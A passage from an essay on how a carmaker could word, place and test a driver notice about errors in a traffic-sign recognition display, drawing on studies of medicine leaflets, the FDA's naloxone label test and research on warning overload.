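On the first morning, a company has not done the tests that would show whether the demonstration was unrealistic, so an accurate notice would not say that it was.

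### Screen, manual and website

Few owners will read 250 words more than once, so the car's screen should show the rule by itself: "The sign display can be wrong. Read the signs." Czupi and Shi displayed their reminders just after a system switched on, and more than half of the people who saw them said they used them to answer the questions. Only the screen reliably reaches someone who borrows the car or buys it second-hand. The reminder should appear at first use, after updates and when the camera's view is poor, since drivers would soon stop noticing a message that appeared on every trip.

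The full notice should open with one press on the display and also appear in the papers that come with the car. The manual can include the long list of causes, such as heavy luggage and soft tyres. The website can include older versions of the notice and the test report, with the routes, the failed runs and the 5% bound on the altered-sign result. For electronic medicine leaflets, Yang and colleagues recommend a visible date and an archive, so that people can check which warning applied at a given time. They also recommend a fallback for readers without internet access, which is a good reason not to make drivers scan a printed code to read the main notice.

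A good summary does not make up for a badly organised manual. In an 80-person comparison that Yang and colleagues review, people liked having a section of headlines at the top of a leaflet, but it did not help them find or understand information.

### Do extra warnings crowd out important ones?

One objection to mentioning altered signs is that drivers have limited attention, and low sun deserves more of it than altered signs do. The Los Angeles Times' *Warning* (2016) quotes researchers who called the American system of product warnings "often one-style-fits-all", despite large differences between products.

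A longer list of warnings can make a product seem safer. Fierce Pharma's *Opposite (side) effect?* describes studies with more than 3,000 American consumers, who rated a drug as less risky when they heard or read all its side effects than when they heard or read only the serious ones. Including the minor effects seems to dilute the impact of the serious ones. According to Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks*, people exposed to the longer list also preferred the drug more and would pay more for it.

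Long lists can also scare people off without teaching them much. Public Citizen's *How Effective is Mandatory Disclosure?* summarises an experiment by Joshua Mitts in which people chose between providers after reading warnings about unexpected contract terms. Three warnings had almost no effect on their choices, while six led 20–30% fewer people to choose the provider concerned. Both sets improved understanding by 9–10%. The result may differ from the one for drug lists because those lists mixed trivial effects with serious ones, while each contract warning described something unwelcome.

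A passage on altered signs could therefore weaken the warning about low sun. Readers might find the passage far-fetched and take the warning less seriously, or find it so vivid that they forget the warning.

The reply is that the passage in the Marlow notice gives drivers nothing new to do, comes after the ordinary causes and never appears on the everyday screen. If the company leaves it out, owners who later learn about such attacks from the news may also conclude that the company hid them. But this reply depends on how people read the notice. A company can check by giving half of its test readers the full notice and the other half the notice without the passage, then asking everyone when the display is most likely to be wrong. If noticeably fewer readers of the full notice mention darkness or low sun, the company should cut the passage to a single sentence and move the rest to the website.

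### What tests of medicine labels have found

Official approval doesn't guarantee that people can use a document. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which users of three leaflets that complied with EU rules found only 75% of the topics they looked for. They understood about 90% of what they found, so they both found and understood only about two-thirds of the topics. More than three-quarters of the failures came from not finding the information, which suggests that a carmaker should improve a notice's headings before its sentences. Users did better with redesigned leaflets.

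American medication guides, which accompany some drugs with serious risks, did worse. The 185 guides in one audit averaged 1,923 words, and the auditors rated only one as suitable for patients. In a test with 449 patients, comprehension averaged 52.7%, and it was 23.7 percentage points lower among people with low literacy. Yet in a later national survey, 87% of people who had received a guide rated it between "about average" and "very easy" to understand. Readers' ratings of a notice's clarity are therefore a poor substitute for checking what they understood.

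The European guideline on medicine leaflets, republished by Kosovo's medicines agency (AKPPM, 2025), describes one way to test them. An interviewer asks at least 20 people about 12 to 15 questions each, in under 45 minutes per person, using different words from the leaflet so that people can't just match phrases. Participants find each answer and explain it in their own words. At least 90% should find the information and 90% of those should understand it, which comes to 16 people out of 20. The leaflet has to meet this target on every question, so a good score on storage can't make up for a bad one on overdoses. The guideline advises companies to avoid trivial questions and to ask about what patients fear most.

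The guideline also recommends amending the leaflet as problems appear and testing it again on new people. In *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*, researchers tested a summary of a medicine's approval on 40 people in four rounds of ten. *An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding* reports average comprehension of at least 86% for leaflets developed through repeated testing, across 17 products and 1,197 people. Some of the researchers work for the drug company Merck, and average comprehension can be high even when readers misunderstand one vital point.

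Twenty people are too few to measure how well the public will understand a notice. If 16 of them answer correctly, the true share among all readers could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A small test can also miss a dangerous reaction. If 5% of drivers would misread the notice as permission to stop watching the road, a test of 20 drivers has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them.

The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* describes a much larger test. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and the agency wanted a label that people could follow without a doctor or pharmacist. It set pass marks for eight objectives before interviewing 710 people, about a third of whom had low literacy. An objective passed only if the lower end of its score's 95% confidence interval reached the mark.

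Six objectives passed and two failed. The most important objective, calling the emergency services immediately, scored 90.3%, but it failed because the lower end of its confidence interval was 87.9%, below the required 90%. The other failed objective combined checking the person, giving a dose and calling for help. More than 95% of people got each of the first two steps right, but only 81.1% got all three right, and only 67.5% of people with low literacy did. So even when most readers understand each step in a notice, many may not understand the whole sequence.

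The FDA accepted the label anyway, noting that the emergency-call result was close to the pass mark and that it had scored answers strictly. Of the 69 people who got that step wrong, 44 would have called, but not immediately. The FDA also advised drug companies to try better wording. Its decision was reasonable for a lifesaving drug during an overdose epidemic. A carmaker judging its own notice would have more to gain from excusing a near miss, so it should publish its pass marks before the test and the results afterwards, including those for failed versions.

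Even a well-understood label may not change what people do. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* reports that often around 90% or more of people understand individual statements, but fewer may choose or use the product correctly, because that requires combining several pieces of information. In an experiment with 1,397 adults that Yang and colleagues review, people understood one-page guides better than a four-page one but did no better at applying the information to decisions. Their review found no comparative study that directly showed fewer medication errors or injuries.

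### Testing for alarm and for false comfort

Tests of written medicine information mostly check whether readers understand the text. A notice about sign recognition must also avoid leaving readers too frightened or too relaxed, so each measure needs both an upper and a lower limit where both are possible. The pass marks below are proposals for the Marlow notice.

| Measure | Too alarmed | Too relaxed | Pass mark |
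|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of wrong displays in 10,000 daylight trips (correct answer: 10) | Over 100 | Under 1 | At most 10% of readers in each group |
| Action when the display shows 70 and the road sign shows 50 | Brakes hard | Drives at 70 | At least 90% slow down smoothly to 50 |
| Glances of three seconds or more away from the road, in a simulator | Watches the display too closely to notice other hazards | Looks at a phone more than drivers who saw no notice | No increase in either |
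| Whether the display is still on after four weeks | Switched it off because of the notice | Not applicable | At most five percentage points more than among drivers who saw no notice |

There is no correct number for the likelihood of deliberate tampering, so testers can't check readers' estimates against one. They can instead ask readers whether the company knows how likely tampering is. The right answer is no, and readers who answer "yes, it is very unlikely" are more reassured than the notice's wording justifies.

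Researchers should assign drivers at random to the model notice, the alarming version, the misleading version or no notice. The two bad versions show whether the test works. If it can't distinguish them from the model notice, it is too weak to show that the model notice is safe.

The last measure requires the most people. If 5% of drivers would switch the display off without having read a notice, a study would need about 430 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, or about 1,700 across all four groups. An online test could measure estimates and intended actions at that scale, while a smaller simulator study would look for large changes in glances. *Don't look here*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), points out that much research on warnings relies on what people say about them rather than what they do, so a company would still need the simulator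 study.

The participants should resemble the people who will drive the car. The European guideline recommends including people who find written information difficult, and excluding doctors and others who work with medicines. A carmaker should similarly leave out its engineers. The company also needs to test translations separately. Pander Maat and colleagues tested leaflet headings on 64 British and 64 Dutch users and found that some wording worked differently in the two languages.

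The company should then repeat the test after at least a month, because people forget and because a warning's effect may reverse over time. Medical Xpress (2014) reports experiments by Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope in which warnings raised concern at first but increased trust in the product when people judged it some time later. If drivers react the same way, a notice that seems slightly alarming on the first day could leave them too relaxed a month later, when they may have forgotten the warning and remember only that the company seemed honest.

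Connected cars allow a further check that medicines do not. The maker could send a new notice to a randomly chosen half of its owners first and, with their permission, compare the two halves for three months. Data from the cars would show how many owners kept the display on, how often they reported errors, and how often they drove above the posted limit after the display showed a higher one.
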